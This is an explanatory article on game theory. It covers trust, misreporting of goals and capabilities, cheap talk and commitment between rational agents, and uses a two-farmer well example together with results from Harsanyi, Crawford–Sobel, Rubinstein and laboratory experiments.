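# Trust and honest reporting of goals and capabilities in cooperation between rational agents

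## What agents must know about each other before they act together

In game theory, an agent is anything that chooses its actions according to its goals, such as a person, a firm, a government or a computer program. Agents with different goals can often do better by cooperating, but to find out how, each needs to know the other's goals and capabilities. They can learn much of this only from each other's reports, and either may gain by reporting falsely. Since the 1960s, economists and later computer scientists have studied when it makes sense to believe such reports and what gives agents a reason to report truthfully.

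Two neighbouring farmers, Ines and Tom, are thinking of digging a shared well. Digging costs 100. The water would be worth 90 to Ines and 70 to Tom, so neither would pay for the well alone. Tom owns a drilling rig that can reach the water, which lies 60 metres down. If both of them know all this, they can calculate whether to dig and how to divide the cost. Together they would get water worth 160 for 100, which leaves a gain of 60 to share. Both are better off than with no well if Tom pays more than 10 and less than 70 and Ines pays the rest. If they split the gain evenly, Ines pays 60, Tom pays 40, and each comes out 30 ahead.

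The *disagreement point* is what each agent gets if they make no deal, here zero for both. A *Pareto improvement* is a change that leaves someone better off and nobody worse off, and an outcome is *Pareto efficient* when no such change remains. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) uses these terms to define cooperation as agents doing something that is better for all of them than something else they might have done.

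The disagreement point affects how Ines and Tom split the cost as well as whether they dig. If Ines could buy water from a farm upstream and come out 20 ahead, she would refuse to pay more than 70 towards the well. Tom would then have to pay at least 30, and the gain left to share would drop from 60 to 40. Ines might also claim to have this option when she does not.

### Utility, and why its scales do not compare

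In theory, an agent's preferences are represented by a *utility function*, which gives higher numbers to outcomes the agent prefers. The sizes of the gaps between the numbers describe how the agent would choose between gambles. If Ines's function gives 0 to no well, 1 to the well at a price of 60, and 3 to a free well, she is indifferent between paying 60 for certain and taking a one-in-three chance of a free well, with no well otherwise. Multiplying every number by 100 and adding 50 gives 50, 150 and 350. A one-in-three chance of 350 and a two-in-three chance of 50 still average 150, so Ines makes the same choices as before. The money figures hide the difficulty that the zero point and unit of a utility function are arbitrary, much as they are in Celsius and Fahrenheit.

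It follows that if the deal is worth 1 on Ines's scale and 40 on Tom's, nobody can conclude that Tom gains more. Rosenschein and Genesereth (1985), in *Deals Among Rational Agents*, warn against exactly this slip: it is tempting to think that a player with a payoff of 4 values it more than another player values a payoff of 3, and utility theory does not ordinarily allow the inference. (One of their own extensions, in which each agent expects the other to be about as demanding as itself, needs such a comparison, and they admit as much.)

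Whether a change is a Pareto improvement depends only on each agent's own ranking, so the units in which the agents measure their preferences don't matter. But the rule "do whatever gives the greatest total" requires an exchange rate between the two agents' scales. An agent free to choose its own unit could get its way by choosing a small one and reporting large numbers. In the case of the well, money supplies an exchange rate, but it measures what each farmer would pay for water, and a rich farmer may pay more for water that helps less.

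### Types and beliefs

Now suppose Ines does not know whether the water is worth 70 or 30 to Tom. An agent's *type* is the set of private facts about its goals and capabilities, and Ines's *beliefs* are the probabilities she assigns to Tom's possible types.

Suppose she can make one take-it-or-leave-it demand for Tom's share of the cost, and Tom accepts whenever he would not lose by it. If she demands 30, he always accepts, so she pays 70 and gains 20. If she demands 70, he accepts only if he values the water at 70. She then pays 30 and gains 60, so at even odds she gains 30 on average. She therefore demands 70, and half the time they don't dig the well, even though it costs 100 and is worth 120 to the two of them. She would demand 30 only if she thought the chance that Tom values the water at 70 was below one in three.

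Her demand and Tom's rule for accepting form an *equilibrium*, meaning that neither could do better by changing strategy while the other's stays the same. An equilibrium can still leave possible gains unrealized, as this one does. In the Nobel Prize's *Popular information* (2007), a lay account of that year's economics award, a piano owner makes the same kind of offer, with a similar result. If she asks a little more than the piano is worth to her, she loses almost nothing when the buyer refuses and gains something when he accepts. She therefore sometimes prices out a buyer who values the piano more than she does.

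In a longer negotiation, Tom would also care what Ines believes about him, Ines would care what Tom thinks she believes, and so on without end. Harsanyi (1967), in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III*, thought this regress was the main reason game theory had made so little progress with players who are unsure of each other, and he found a way to avoid it. In his example, two firms compete on price, and neither knows the other's costs or financial resources, or how much the other has found out. Harsanyi replaces this situation with a game in which chance first draws each firm's costs and resources and its information about its rival. Each firm sees only its own draws, but both know the probability distribution over all of them. Every belief about a belief then follows from that distribution, and the ordinary methods for finding an equilibrium apply. An agent's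 type in this sense includes what it knows as well as what it wants and has.

Harsanyi's approach assumes that both sides start from the same odds. He relies on this assumption for most of his analysis, and only later considers players whose beliefs are inconsistent with each other. The assumption is a strong one for strangers, because two farmers who have never met have no obvious reason to agree on how often a neighbour is desperate for water.

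Not knowing the other agent's type can do harm even when neither agent has a reason to lie. In a small game that Dafoe and colleagues describe, two researchers each choose between problems C and D. One strictly prefers C and would rather not work alone. The other is happy with either problem as long as they work on it together. If both choose C, each gets a payoff of 1. But if the flexible researcher doesn't know what the other prefers and guesses D, the flexible researcher gets 0 and the other, alone on C, gets 0.5. The researcher who prefers C could prevent this by saying so, and has every reason to be truthful. Tom, by contrast, has a reason to mislead Ines, because if the water is worth 70 to him, he does better when she thinks it is worth 30.

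### False reports and broken promises

A *misreport* is a statement by an agent about its own type that differs from the truth, whether by invention, exaggeration or omission. *Trust* is the probability that one agent assigns to another's report being true, or to the other cooperating as promised. The *trust threshold* is the lowest level of trust at which going ahead is worth the risk.

Suppose the farmers agree to state what the water is worth to them and then split the gain evenly. Tom says 50 when the true figure is 70. The stated gain is now 40, so Ines pays 70 and Tom pays 30 to leave each of them 20 ahead. Tom's true gain is 40, but he would have gained only 30 by being honest. Ines can reason in the same way. If she says 60 and Tom says 35, their stated values add up to 95 and the well appears to cost more than it is worth, so they don't build it and lose the whole gain of 60. Understating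 values in this way is a well-known reason that worthwhile joint projects fail.

A false report about capabilities does a different kind of damage. If Tom claims that his rig drills to 80 metres but it only reaches 40, the farmers pay for a dry hole. Tom might also understate what he can offer, saying that the rig is free for only a few days so that Ines has to hire a crew. Harsanyi's mathematics treats goals and capabilities alike, since a firm's costs and resources determine its payoffs. In practice, they differ in the evidence available. Ines can ask to see the rig drill a test hole, but she can't learn from it how much Tom would pay for water.

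Even if Tom reports everything truthfully, he may agree to pay 40 when the water comes and then not pay. Myerson (2007), in *Perspectives on Mechanism Design in Economic Theory*, distinguishes *adverse selection*, the problem of getting people to share private information honestly, from *moral hazard*, the problem of getting them to act as the plan requires when others cannot easily watch them. Moral hazard includes broken promises like Tom's, but also quiet slacking, which can be hard to tell from a false claim of ability. If the drill stops at 40 metres, Ines may never learn whether it could go no deeper or Tom was saving fuel.

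The prisoner's dilemma is a commitment problem without an information problem. In Dafoe and colleagues' version, each player gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect, while a player who defects against a cooperator gets 1.5 and leaves the other with −0.5. Both players know these payoffs, and each gets more by defecting whatever the other does, so better understanding would not change their choices. It would help if one player could bind itself to cooperate if and only if the other does.

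Reneging still bears on honest reporting because a promise is partly a report of what the speaker intends, and Ines has less reason to believe Tom's promise if he can break it without penalty. The two problems are also linked because, as Dafoe and colleagues note, solving one can sometimes make it unnecessary to solve the other. If Tom pays his 40 in advance, Ines no longer needs to know whether he is the kind of neighbour who pays.

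### Four ways to get information across

An agent that wants the other side to believe something has four broad means of bringing that about.

- *Cheap talk* consists of messages that cost nothing, bind no one and cannot be checked. Tom's remark that the water is worth only 30 to him is cheap talk. The listener can set it only against what she knows of the speaker's interests.
- A *costly signal* is an action that reveals an agent's type because other types would find it too expensive. The textbook case, which Dafoe and colleagues repeat, is a good grade in an arduous course as a sign of aptitude. Tom could send one by turning down Ines's demand and going without water for a dry month, which would hurt him more if he valued the water at 70.
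- *Verifiable disclosure* is evidence that its holder can withhold but not fake, such as an inspector's sealed record of how deep the rig has drilled.
- A *binding commitment* removes one of the agent's own options or attaches a penalty to it. Tom might sign a contract to pay Ines 100 if the rig fails to reach 60 metres.

These categories overlap. Some behaviour is impossible to fake, and Dafoe and colleagues treat it as the extreme case of a costly signal, where the cost to the wrong type is infinite. Tom's contract protects Ines if the rig fails, but his willingness to sign it also gives her evidence about the rig beforehand, since an owner who knew that it stopped at 40 metres would be unlikely to sign.

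### How the question arose

In economics, the question arose from the debate over socialism and capitalism. As Myerson tells it, economists could show that free markets allocate goods efficiently under certain conditions, but this did not prove that a planned economy could do no better. Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that economists should compare the two systems by how they communicate information, because every economic institution has to gather information about desires and resources that is scattered among many people. Leonid Hurwicz formalized the idea in 1960 by defining a *mechanism* as a game in which participants send messages and a fixed rule turns the messages into an outcome. In 1972 he asked why participants would send truthful messages. Rules are *incentive compatible* if no agent can gain by misreporting when the others report truthfully. The farmers' rule of splitting the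 stated gain evenly is not incentive compatible, since Tom gained 10 by saying 50. A second requirement, *voluntary participation*, is that every agent, knowing its own type, expects to do at least as well by taking part as by staying out.

In computer science, "negotiation" has meant two different things, as Zlotkin and Rosenschein (1996) point out. Some researchers study it as a way of sharing out tasks within a system that has one overall goal, and others study it between agents that serve separate parties. In the early 1980s almost all the work was of the first kind. Rosenschein and Genesereth, in a report that first appeared in December 1984, called its premise the "benevolent agent assumption": agents have identical or non-conflicting goals, so they help one another and give information when asked. They thought this assumption would fail in many real settings. Two automated secretaries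 scheduling a meeting serve different owners, and self-driving military vehicles from two allied armies may have different missions. Even enemies may both prefer to avoid a fight for the moment.

In one model, each agent lists the joint actions it would accept. Any joint action on every list can become the deal, and if there are several, a fair arbiter picks one. Every agent must then carry out its part. When such deals are available, agents cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma if they know that the others reason as they do. But the promises are binding and every agent can see the payoffs, so there are no private goals to lie about.

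Research on lying soon followed. In *Negotiation and Task Sharing Among Autonomous Agents in Cooperative Domains*, Zlotkin and Rosenschein (1989) considered agents that hide some of their tasks from the agents they bargain with. In *Incomplete Information and Deception in Multi-Agent Negotiation* (1991), they studied a simplified world of movable blocks and showed that lying benefits the liar in some encounters. In *The case of the lying postman* (1993), they observed that much research on negotiation still assumed complete knowledge or truthful agents.

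## Working out how much trust a joint action needs

Suppose Ines and Tom have dug their well and now need to clear the ditch that carries its water to both farms. Each decides, without seeing what the other does, whether to spend the week clearing half of the ditch (cooperate) or working on their own fields (hold back). Each gets 4 if both clear their halves and 2 if both stay on their fields. If only one clears half the ditch, that farmer has wasted the week and gets 0, while the other gets 3 from a week's work on the field and a little extra water. In the table, Ines's payoff comes first.

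| | Tom cooperates | Tom holds back |
|---|---|---|
| **Ines cooperates** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Ines holds back** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Game theorists call this a *stag hunt*, after Rousseau's two hunters, who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a hare alone. Unlike in the prisoner's dilemma, Ines does better by turning up if she expects Tom to turn up. But if she expects him to stay at home, she should stay at home too, so both turning up and both staying at home are equilibria.

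Let *p* be the probability Ines assigns to Tom cooperating. If she cooperates, she expects 4*p*. If she holds back, she expects 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), which is 2 + *p*. The two are equal when *p* is 2/3, which is her trust threshold. Compared with holding back, cooperating gets her 1 more if Tom cooperates (4 rather than 3) and 2 less if he doesn't (0 rather than 2), so she needs odds of at least two to one that he will.

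In general, let *R* be the payoff when both cooperate, *T* the payoff for holding back while the other cooperates, *P* the payoff when both hold back, and *S* the payoff for cooperating alone. As long as *R* is greater than *T* and *P* is greater than *S*, the threshold is

*p*\* = (*P* − *S*) / ((*R* − *T*) + (*P* − *S*)).

For the ditch, the threshold is (2 − 0)/((4 − 3) + (2 − 0)) = 2/3. If a clear ditch were worth 6 instead of 4, the threshold would fall to 2/5. It would fall to 1/2 if a neighbour promised to compensate a lone digger, raising *S* from 0 to 1, or if poor fields made staying at home worth only 1 to each. But if holding back while the other worked were worth 3.5, Ines would need to be 80% sure that Tom would work. *Cooperation under the security dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) describes the same influences on states, which are more likely to cooperate when they lose little by being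 exploited, gain little by exploiting others, and do much better under mutual cooperation than mutual noncooperation.

Multiplying all four payoffs by ten leaves the threshold at 2/3, so a larger project doesn't need more trust merely because it is larger. This is true of utilities but often not of money, because losing ten weeks' income may be much more than ten times as bad as losing one week's. Ines also doesn't need to compare her utilities with Tom's, because her threshold depends only on her own.

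### The agent that always holds back

Ines may doubt Tom because his payoffs may differ from hers. Suppose he has little land near the ditch and values joint success at only 2.5, with his other payoffs unchanged. Then he holds back whatever Ines does, because he gets 3 rather than 2.5 if she cooperates and 2 rather than 0 if she doesn't. The formula would put his threshold at 4/3, which is higher than any probability can be. Tom is the *untrustworthy* type if he values joint success at 2.5, and the *trustworthy* type if he values it at 4. The untrustworthy type need not be malicious, and even he would rather both cleared the ditch than neither did.

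The political scientist Andrew Kydd developed a theory of trust between states, most fully in his book *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005). In it, a benign state would rather return another's cooperation than exploit it, while a hostile state would rather exploit it. Each state knows its own type but not the other's, and Kydd defines trust as the probability it assigns to the other being benign (Yoder and Haynes 2020, *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*). Below a minimum level of trust, even a benign state will not risk cooperating.

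Kydd defines trust as a belief about the other player's type, whereas Ines's threshold applies to the probability that Tom will act. The two probabilities are the same only if trustworthy players do cooperate. In *Mistrust, Misperception, and Misunderstanding*, Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2023) derive a condition for such cooperation in a simplified version of Kydd's model. They set the payoff from mutual cooperation at 1 and from mutual conflict at 0. If *g* is the payoff for attacking a cooperative opponent and *l* is the loss from cooperating alone, cooperation can be an equilibrium only if the chance of facing a bad type is at most 1/(1 + *l*/(1 − *g*)). In the ditch example, *g* = 0.5 and *l* = 1 on this scale, so that chance can be at most 1/3 and trust must be at least 2/3.

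Suppose that Ines and Tom are both trustworthy, but each thinks there is only a 60% chance that the other is. Even if Ines assumes that a trustworthy Tom would cooperate, she expects 2.4 from cooperating and 2.6 from holding back. They both hold back and get 2 each instead of 4, although neither wanted to exploit the other. Above the threshold they can cooperate, but they may still both hold back if each expects the other to, even if each is 99% sure that the other is trustworthy. A promise might change that expectation, but a farmer who plans to hold back also gains if the other believes the promise.

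Both players have to meet their trust thresholds. If Ines is 90% sure of Tom but he is only 50% sure of her, he won't cooperate, whatever his type. Once she realizes this, her trust in him no longer gives her a reason to cooperate.

The order of moves also matters. Suppose Ines digs first and Tom can see what she has done, so he no longer has to guess. If he is trustworthy, he will then dig too, so her expected payoff from digging is 4 times the probability that he is trustworthy. If she holds back, so will he, and she gets 2. She therefore needs only 50% trust to dig. Acemoglu and Wolitzky find that above that level, the equilibrium in which both always hold back disappears.

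Digging first has less of an advantage if Tom may misread her action. If he mistakes her digging for idleness with probability *m*, and then holds back, she needs trust of 1/(2(1 − *m*)). That is 56% if he is wrong one time in ten. If he is wrong one time in four, it is 2/3, the same as when they choose at the same time, and above that error rate digging first takes more trust.

Yoder and Haynes tested Kydd's theory with 321 subjects, almost all undergraduates. They assigned each player a benign or hostile type and told the players that their partner had a 1/3, 1/2 or 2/3 chance of being benign. The game had two rounds because Kydd argues in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000) that players can build trust by first cooperating in a smaller game. In the second round, a benign player received $1 if both cooperated, $0.67 for defecting alone, $0.33 if both defected and nothing for cooperating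 alone. The threshold for that round, taken by itself, is 1/2.

In the model, two benign players always cooperate in the second round if the initial chance of a benign partner was 1/2 or 2/3. In the experiment, they cooperated much less often. When the initial chance was 1/3, benign pairs failed to cooperate 60–80% of the time, even with the medium first-round stakes that should have helped them most.

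This may be partly because benign players don't always cooperate. If only seven in ten do, a 2/3 chance of a benign partner is only a 47% chance of a cooperative one, below the threshold of 1/2. The dollar amounts may also understate how much people dislike being exploited. If cooperating alone feels like losing $0.33 rather than gaining nothing, the threshold rises to 2/3.

### When both agents want the same thing

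Agents that care about exactly the same outcomes have no reason to deceive each other, but they can still fail to cooperate if they don't know that their goals match. Suppose two charitable funders both want only to get as many people as possible treated for malaria. One could treat 8,000 people with her own staff. The other has better clinics and could treat 10,000 with the same money, but if he secretly cared about something else, he would treat nobody. She should give him the money only if she is at least 80% sure that he shares her goal. If she is only 70% sure, she keeps it, and 2,000 people whom both funders wanted to help go untreated.

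One objection is that people who seem to share values usually don't. The citizens of a dictatorship may all want the dictator gone, but each would rather somebody else took the risk of rebelling. This conflict of interests could explain their difficulty even if they had no doubts about each other's values. That seems right about the citizens, but the funders have no such conflict, since neither cares who does the treating. Because they share a goal, neither has a motive to lie, but sharing it doesn't give either of them evidence that the other has no such motive.

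### Groups

Suppose ten farmers share a longer ditch, and one uncleared stretch blocks it. A farmer who digs gets 4 if the other nine also dig and 0 otherwise. A farmer who holds back gets 3 if the other nine dig and 2 otherwise. The threshold is still 2/3, but it now applies to the probability that all nine others dig. If each of them is 95% likely to dig, independently of the rest, that probability is 0.95 to the ninth power, or about 63%. Ines should therefore hold back, even though 95% would be enough for her to dig with any one of these neighbours alone.

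With 95% trust in each member, the largest group that clears the threshold has eight members. A group of ten needs about 95.6% trust in each member, and a group of a hundred needs about 99.6%. A group of nine at 95% falls just short. Its trustworthy members make the same calculation about one another and all hold back, so the true chance of success is zero rather than 63%.

The 63% figure holds only if the farmers fail independently. If they all belong to an irrigation club whose members either all keep their word or all break it, the chance that all nine turn up might be 95%, and Ines would have no trouble joining them. Whether a large group can cooperate therefore depends on how correlated its members' types are, as well as on how trustworthy each member is.

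A project that can survive a few defectors needs much less trust, but it can give even a trustworthy member a reason to let the others do the work. Suppose any eight of the ten farmers can clear the ditch. If Ines digs, the project succeeds as long as at least seven of the other nine turn up, which has a probability of 99%. Her work decides the outcome only when exactly seven others dig, which happens about 6% of the time. If staying at home would give her a payoff of 3 from a successful project, she still prefers to dig. But if she would get the whole benefit and save herself the effort, for a payoff of 4.5, she expects about 4.3 from staying at home and 4.0 from digging.

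### Doubts about doubts

Rubinstein's *The Electronic Mail Game* (1989) showed that small doubts far along the chain of beliefs about beliefs can prevent cooperation. Strzalecki's *Depth of Reasoning and Higher Order Beliefs* (2014) presents the game as a story about two generals, North and South, who face an enemy that is equally likely to be strong or weak. Each general gets 1 if both attack a weak enemy, 0 for staying put, and −2 for attacking alone or attacking a strong enemy. Against a weak enemy, the trust threshold is again 2/3.

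Only North learns whether the enemy is weak. If it is, her computer sends South a message. His computer automatically confirms receipt, hers confirms the confirmation, and so on until a message is lost. Each message has a small chance of being lost, say 1%. Each general sees only how many messages his or her own computer has sent.

1. If the enemy is strong, North stays put.
2. Suppose South has received nothing. Either the enemy is strong, or it is weak and the first message went missing. The enemy is a hundred times more likely to be strong, so South stays put.
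3. Suppose North knows that the enemy is weak but has had no reply to her first message. Either it went missing, or it arrived and the reply went missing. The chance of the first is 1%, and of the second 99% of 1%. Given that one of them happened, there is a 50.25% chance that South received nothing and, by step 2, will stay put. North can be at most 49.75% confident that he will attack, which is below 2/3, so she stays put.
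4. Suppose South has received one message, but his reply has had no answer. By the same calculation, it is slightly more likely than not that North never got his reply. In that case, by step 3, she stays put, and so he does too.

The same argument applies after any finite number of messages, whether five or five hundred, so neither general attacks. Both know that the enemy is weak, each knows that the other knows it, and so on through many layers. A fact is *common knowledge* when these layers never end, but here they always stop somewhere. If the generals had common knowledge that the enemy was weak, attacking together would be an equilibrium.

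Making the network more reliable would not help, because even if only one message in a million went missing, a general waiting for a reply would still think it slightly more likely than not that their last message had not arrived. Lowering the threshold would help. If a general lost only 0.5 by attacking a weak enemy alone, the threshold would be 1/3, and 49.75% would be enough for North to attack at step 3.

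Removing the confirmations would also help. If the computers sent only the first message, North could be 99% sure that South had received it. She would attack, and so would he if he received it. *Coordination in an email game without "almost common knowledge"* (2003) describes a similar solution, in which a mediator informs both players in the same way and they can coordinate if messages fail rarely enough. With separate messages that fail independently and a threshold of 2/3, any failure rate below one in three is low enough. So the generals can coordinate without common knowledge if the gaps in what they know have the right pattern. But Rubinstein's result does not depend on every detail of his story. According to *Faulty Communication*, a paper on variations of the game, it still holds when the timing of the messages is more realistic, and for groups of more than two who meet publicly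 but never all at once.

Acharya and Ramsay (2013), in *The Calculus of the Security Dilemma*, apply this reasoning to trust between states. In their model, two countries are unsure whether military technology favours attack, which would make their situation a prisoner's dilemma, or defence, which would make it a stag hunt. In one version, one country sees the true balance and the other sees it with a small error. In the only equilibrium, both countries always defect. This holds even when a country's reading is so far into the range favouring defence that it is certain each would cooperate if the other did, and certain that the other country is certain of this too.

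To see why, suppose that the stag-hunt payoffs are those of the ditch and that some readings lead a country to cooperate. A country that gets the lowest such reading thinks there is an even chance that the other's reading is lower still, in which case the other defects. Its trust is therefore at most 1/2, less than the 2/3 it needs, so it would not cooperate. The argument requires that sufficiently low readings make a country certain that it is in a prisoner's dilemma, and that a country with any higher reading thinks it likely enough that the other's is lower. With these payoffs, that means more than one chance in three. Acharya and Ramsay do not claim that leaders work through such chains of reasoning. They treat the chains as a metaphor for leaders' suspicions about how their counterparts see them.

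### How far people follow the chain

Rubinstein found it hard to believe that real players would fail to coordinate after many messages. He suspected that this intuition conflicts with the theory because people do not reason by mathematical induction. Strzalecki makes this suspicion precise by supposing that each player can reason through only a limited number of steps and believes that the other can manage fewer.

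In Strzalecki's basic case, a level-0 player always attacks. A level-1 player expects the other to attack, so she attacks unless the enemy is, or probably is, strong. A level-2 North who has had no reply to her first message knows that a level-0 South will attack regardless, but a level-1 South will attack only if the message reached him. If she thinks there is at least a 34% chance that South is at level 0, her trust that he will attack reaches 2/3 and she attacks. This breaks the chain of reasoning against attacking, so generals at higher levels also attack after one or more messages.

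Strzalecki proves that some fixed number of messages is enough for players at every level to coordinate, as long as high-level players think it likely enough that their opponent is well below them. This remains true if up to a third of players can reason without limit, provided they know how few they are. But if every player thinks the other is exactly one level below, the number of messages needed keeps rising with the level, so no single number is enough for everyone. The result also depends on what the simplest players do, because if they never attack, nobody else does either.

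Strzalecki discusses an experiment, described by Colin Camerer in 2003, in which subjects played a version of Rubinstein's game several times with changing partners. Early on, very few held back from attacking, and nobody did after six or more messages. But with repetition, subjects wanted more and more messages before they would attack, until they wanted more than the experiment allowed. Experience thus made them worse at cooperating and moved them towards Rubinstein's conclusion. Strzalecki suggests that they may have revised their view of how deeply others reason, or had more time to think the game through. The limit on messages meant that the game was not quite Rubinstein's, and Strzalecki notes that subjects have behaved differently in similar coordination games.

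## Judging whether an unbacked statement can be believed

Tom's promise to clear his half of the ditch is cheap talk, and so is his remark about what the water is worth to him. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, think it is a mistake to ignore such statements just because making them does not directly change what either side gets. A listener who acts on a statement does change what both sides get, and a speaker whose interests are close enough to hers loses by misleading her.

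In their example, a firm can give Sally a demanding job or an easy one, and only she knows how able she is. If she would be miserable in the wrong job, she tells the truth and the firm can believe her. If she wants the demanding job whatever her ability, perhaps because it pays better, she claims high ability and the firm learns nothing. Most dealings fall between these two cases.

### A speaker who wants a little more

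In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) worked out how much a speaker can convey in these intermediate cases. Suppose the ditch has a gate on Ines's land that lets water through to Tom's. She can set it anywhere from 0 (closed) to 1 (fully open). The right setting, *t*, depends on how dry Tom's fields are. Only Tom knows *t*, and Ines thinks every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely. She wants to set the gate at *t*, but Tom wants it at *t* + 0.1. Each loses the square of the distance between the actual setting and the one they want. The 0.1 is Tom's *bias*, *b*, and Ines knows it.

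Tom can't credibly report the exact figure. If Ines believed him, he would add 0.1. If she subtracted 0.1 to correct for this, he would add 0.2, and so on. But he can credibly say something vaguer. Suppose he tells her only whether his fields are "damp" or "dry", and that he says "damp" when *t* is below some cut-off *c*. Ines then sets the gate in the middle of the range that each word covers: at *c*/2 for "damp" and (1 + *c*)/2 for "dry". For Tom to use the words honestly on both sides of the cut-off, he must be indifferent between them exactly at it. There he wants *c* + *b*, so the two settings must be equally far from that point:

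(*c* + *b*) − *c*/2 = (1 + *c*)/2 − (*c* + *b*), which gives *c* = 1/2 − 2*b*.

With a bias of 0.1, the cut-off is 0.3, and Ines sets the gate at 0.15 if Tom says "damp" and 0.65 if he says "dry". If *t* is 0.25, Tom wants 0.35, which is closer to 0.15, so he says "damp". If *t* is 0.35, he wants 0.45, which is closer to 0.65, so he says "dry". He would still like to exaggerate a little, but he could only do so by saying "dry" when *t* is below 0.3, and that would move the gate too far.

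A cut-off of 0.5 would not work, because Ines would set the gate at 0.25 or 0.75, and Tom would then say "dry" whenever *t* was above 0.4. So "dry", the word he is tempted to overuse, has to cover a wider range. As the bias grows, the cut-off falls, reaching zero at a bias of 0.25. Tom then says "dry" whatever the state of his fields, and Ines learns nothing.

Tom can use more words when his bias is smaller. The same indifference condition makes each range wider than the one below it by 4*b*, so *N* words fit only if 2*bN*(*N* − 1) is less than 1. Tom could use up to three words with a bias of 0.05, and up to seven with a bias of 0.01. Crawford and Sobel proved that, under standard assumptions, in every equilibrium the speaker reports only which of several ranges contains the truth. Under further assumptions, the listener does better when the two sides' preferences are closer, provided they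 use as many ranges as they can.

If Tom said nothing, Ines would set the gate at 0.5, and her average loss would be 0.083. Hearing just "damp" or "dry" reduces her loss to 0.031, and Tom's falls from 0.093 to 0.041. If he could bind himself to report *t* exactly, his loss would be 0.01, so his temptation to exaggerate raises his average loss as much as hers. They might also do better by talking for longer. *Long Cheap Talk* (Aumann and Hart, 2003) shows that a long conversation can achieve more than a single message, even when only one side has anything to reveal.

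Even so, there is always another equilibrium, which game theorists call *babbling*, in which Ines ignores Tom and he, knowing this, says whatever comes into his head. Farrell and Rabin find babbling absurd when the speaker has no reason to lie, because people who share a language start from what the words usually mean and then ask why the speaker would want them to believe that.

People may not reveal everything they could. Suppose Sally knows which of two tasks is worth doing, and would rather be hired as a manager who chooses the task than reveal it and be paid less. There is an equilibrium in which she reveals it, but only because the firm takes anything she says, even "I'd rather not tell you", as naming one of the tasks, which a firm that understood English would not do.

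### Two tests for a promise

Tom's promise to dig concerns what he will do, and Farrell and Rabin propose two tests for such statements. A statement is *self-committing* if the speaker has a reason to do what he said once the listener believes it. It is *self-signalling* if the speaker wants the listener to believe it when it is true, and only then. If two friends want to eat together and one says "I'm off to the Italian place", her statement passes both tests. She will go there if she thinks her friend will, and she gains nothing by sending him to the wrong restaurant.

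In the stag hunt over the ditch, Tom's promise passes only the first test. If Ines believes him, she will dig, and he then gets 4 for digging but only 3 for holding back. But even if he means to hold back, he gets 3 if she digs and 2 if she doesn't, so he still wants her to believe he will dig. Since Tom would make the promise whatever he intended, hearing it should leave Ines exactly as confident as before. The game theorist Robert Aumann raised this objection in 1990.

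The objection depends on Tom getting more from holding back when Ines digs than when she holds back too. Suppose he got only 1 for holding back while she dug, say because the extra water flooded his uncleared half. Then if he planned to hold back, he would want her to do the same, and his promise to dig would pass both tests. In the prisoner's dilemma his promise would fail both, since he would hold back even if she believed him.

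A promise does even less to show which type Tom is. The untrustworthy Tom, who values joint success at only 2.5, would also like Ines to dig, so he makes the same promise. If her trust that he was the trustworthy type began at 60%, it stays at 60%, below the 2/3 she needs. A promise could at best help two farmers who already trust each other enough but might both stay at home because each expects the other to.

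Joseph Farrell argued in 1988 that even this limited help depends on when Tom decides what to do. If he decides before he speaks, Aumann's objection is compelling. But if he speaks first, he may reason that Ines probably believed him, in which case his best choice is to dig. Farrell and Rabin suspected that talk would help people considerably in coordinating to hunt the stag, though they recognized that the objection was a strong one.

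### What people did with such promises

Charness (1998), in *Pre-Play Communication and Credibility*, tested the objection on students in Barcelona. They played three stag hunts of Aumann's kind for small sums, with a random partner each round. One player in each pair first ticked a box to show which action he or she intended, and then both chose. Senders promised to cooperate 315 times out of 330. They kept 94% of these promises, and receivers cooperated in response just as often. Without messages, only 35% of choices were cooperative.

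Charness also made some senders choose their action before writing the message, and told everyone so. This should have given receivers the doubts that Aumann described, and many did have them. After a promise, the rate of cooperation was only 52%, ranging from 7% in one group to 100% in another. When the game was a prisoner's dilemma, senders still promised to cooperate in 79% of rounds, but only 10% of all choices were cooperative, so these students were willing to break a written promise when doing so benefited them.

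Students in Manchester behaved differently. In *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?*, Clark, Kay and Sefton (1997) had both players announce their intentions by computer before choosing. They compared three games that differ mainly in whether a player who plans to hold back wants the other to cooperate. Such a player doesn't care in the first game, wants the other to cooperate in the second (Aumann's case), and wants the other to hold back as well in the third.

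| | Game I | Game II | Game III |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Hold back while the other cooperates | 800 | 900 | 700 |
| Both hold back | 800 | 700 | 900 |
| Cooperate alone | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Times both promised to cooperate | 148 | 130 | 25 |
| Times both then did | 137 (93%) | 32 (25%) | 18 (72%) |

Players promised to cooperate about equally often in the first two games, but their promises were much less reliable in Game II. Given how others behaved in that game, the most profitable strategy was to promise cooperation and then hold back, as Aumann's objection suggests it might be. Talk still helped a little, raising the share of rounds in which both players cooperated from 5.5% to 18.5%. In Game III, players had every reason to be honest, and fewer than half of their announcements were for cooperation. Many used the messages to agree that both would hold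 back, which paid 900 without the risk of cooperating.

Risk can't fully explain the difference between the two cities. Charness's riskiest game and Clark and colleagues' Game II have the same trust threshold, 7/8, yet both players cooperated after 87% of the promises in Barcelona and only 25% of the mutual promises in Manchester. The experiments also differed in whether one player or both made announcements, whether they used paper or a computer, and who took part. Nobody has separated the effects of these differences within the two studies.

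In both places, though, people were about as cautious as the behaviour around them warranted. In Barcelona, receivers could expect a promise to be kept about nine times in ten, which was enough to justify cooperating. In Manchester, a player who had exchanged promises in Game II had only an even chance that the other would cooperate, well short of the 7/8 needed. So whether Ines should believe Tom's promise depends partly on whether farmers in their valley usually believe such promises, which she can't work out from the payoffs.

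### When a few hostile types frighten everyone

Baliga and Sjöström (2004), in *Arms Races and Negotiations*, found conditions under which talk between two governments that fear each other helps a great deal. Aumann's objection seems to rule out useful talk in this situation, though, since each government wants the other to stay unarmed whatever it plans to do itself.

In their model, two states decide at the same time whether to acquire new weapons. For almost every state, the best outcome is that neither arms, but it will arm if it thinks the other is likely enough to do so. A few states are hostile and arm regardless. A state cannot infer anything about the other's type from its own.

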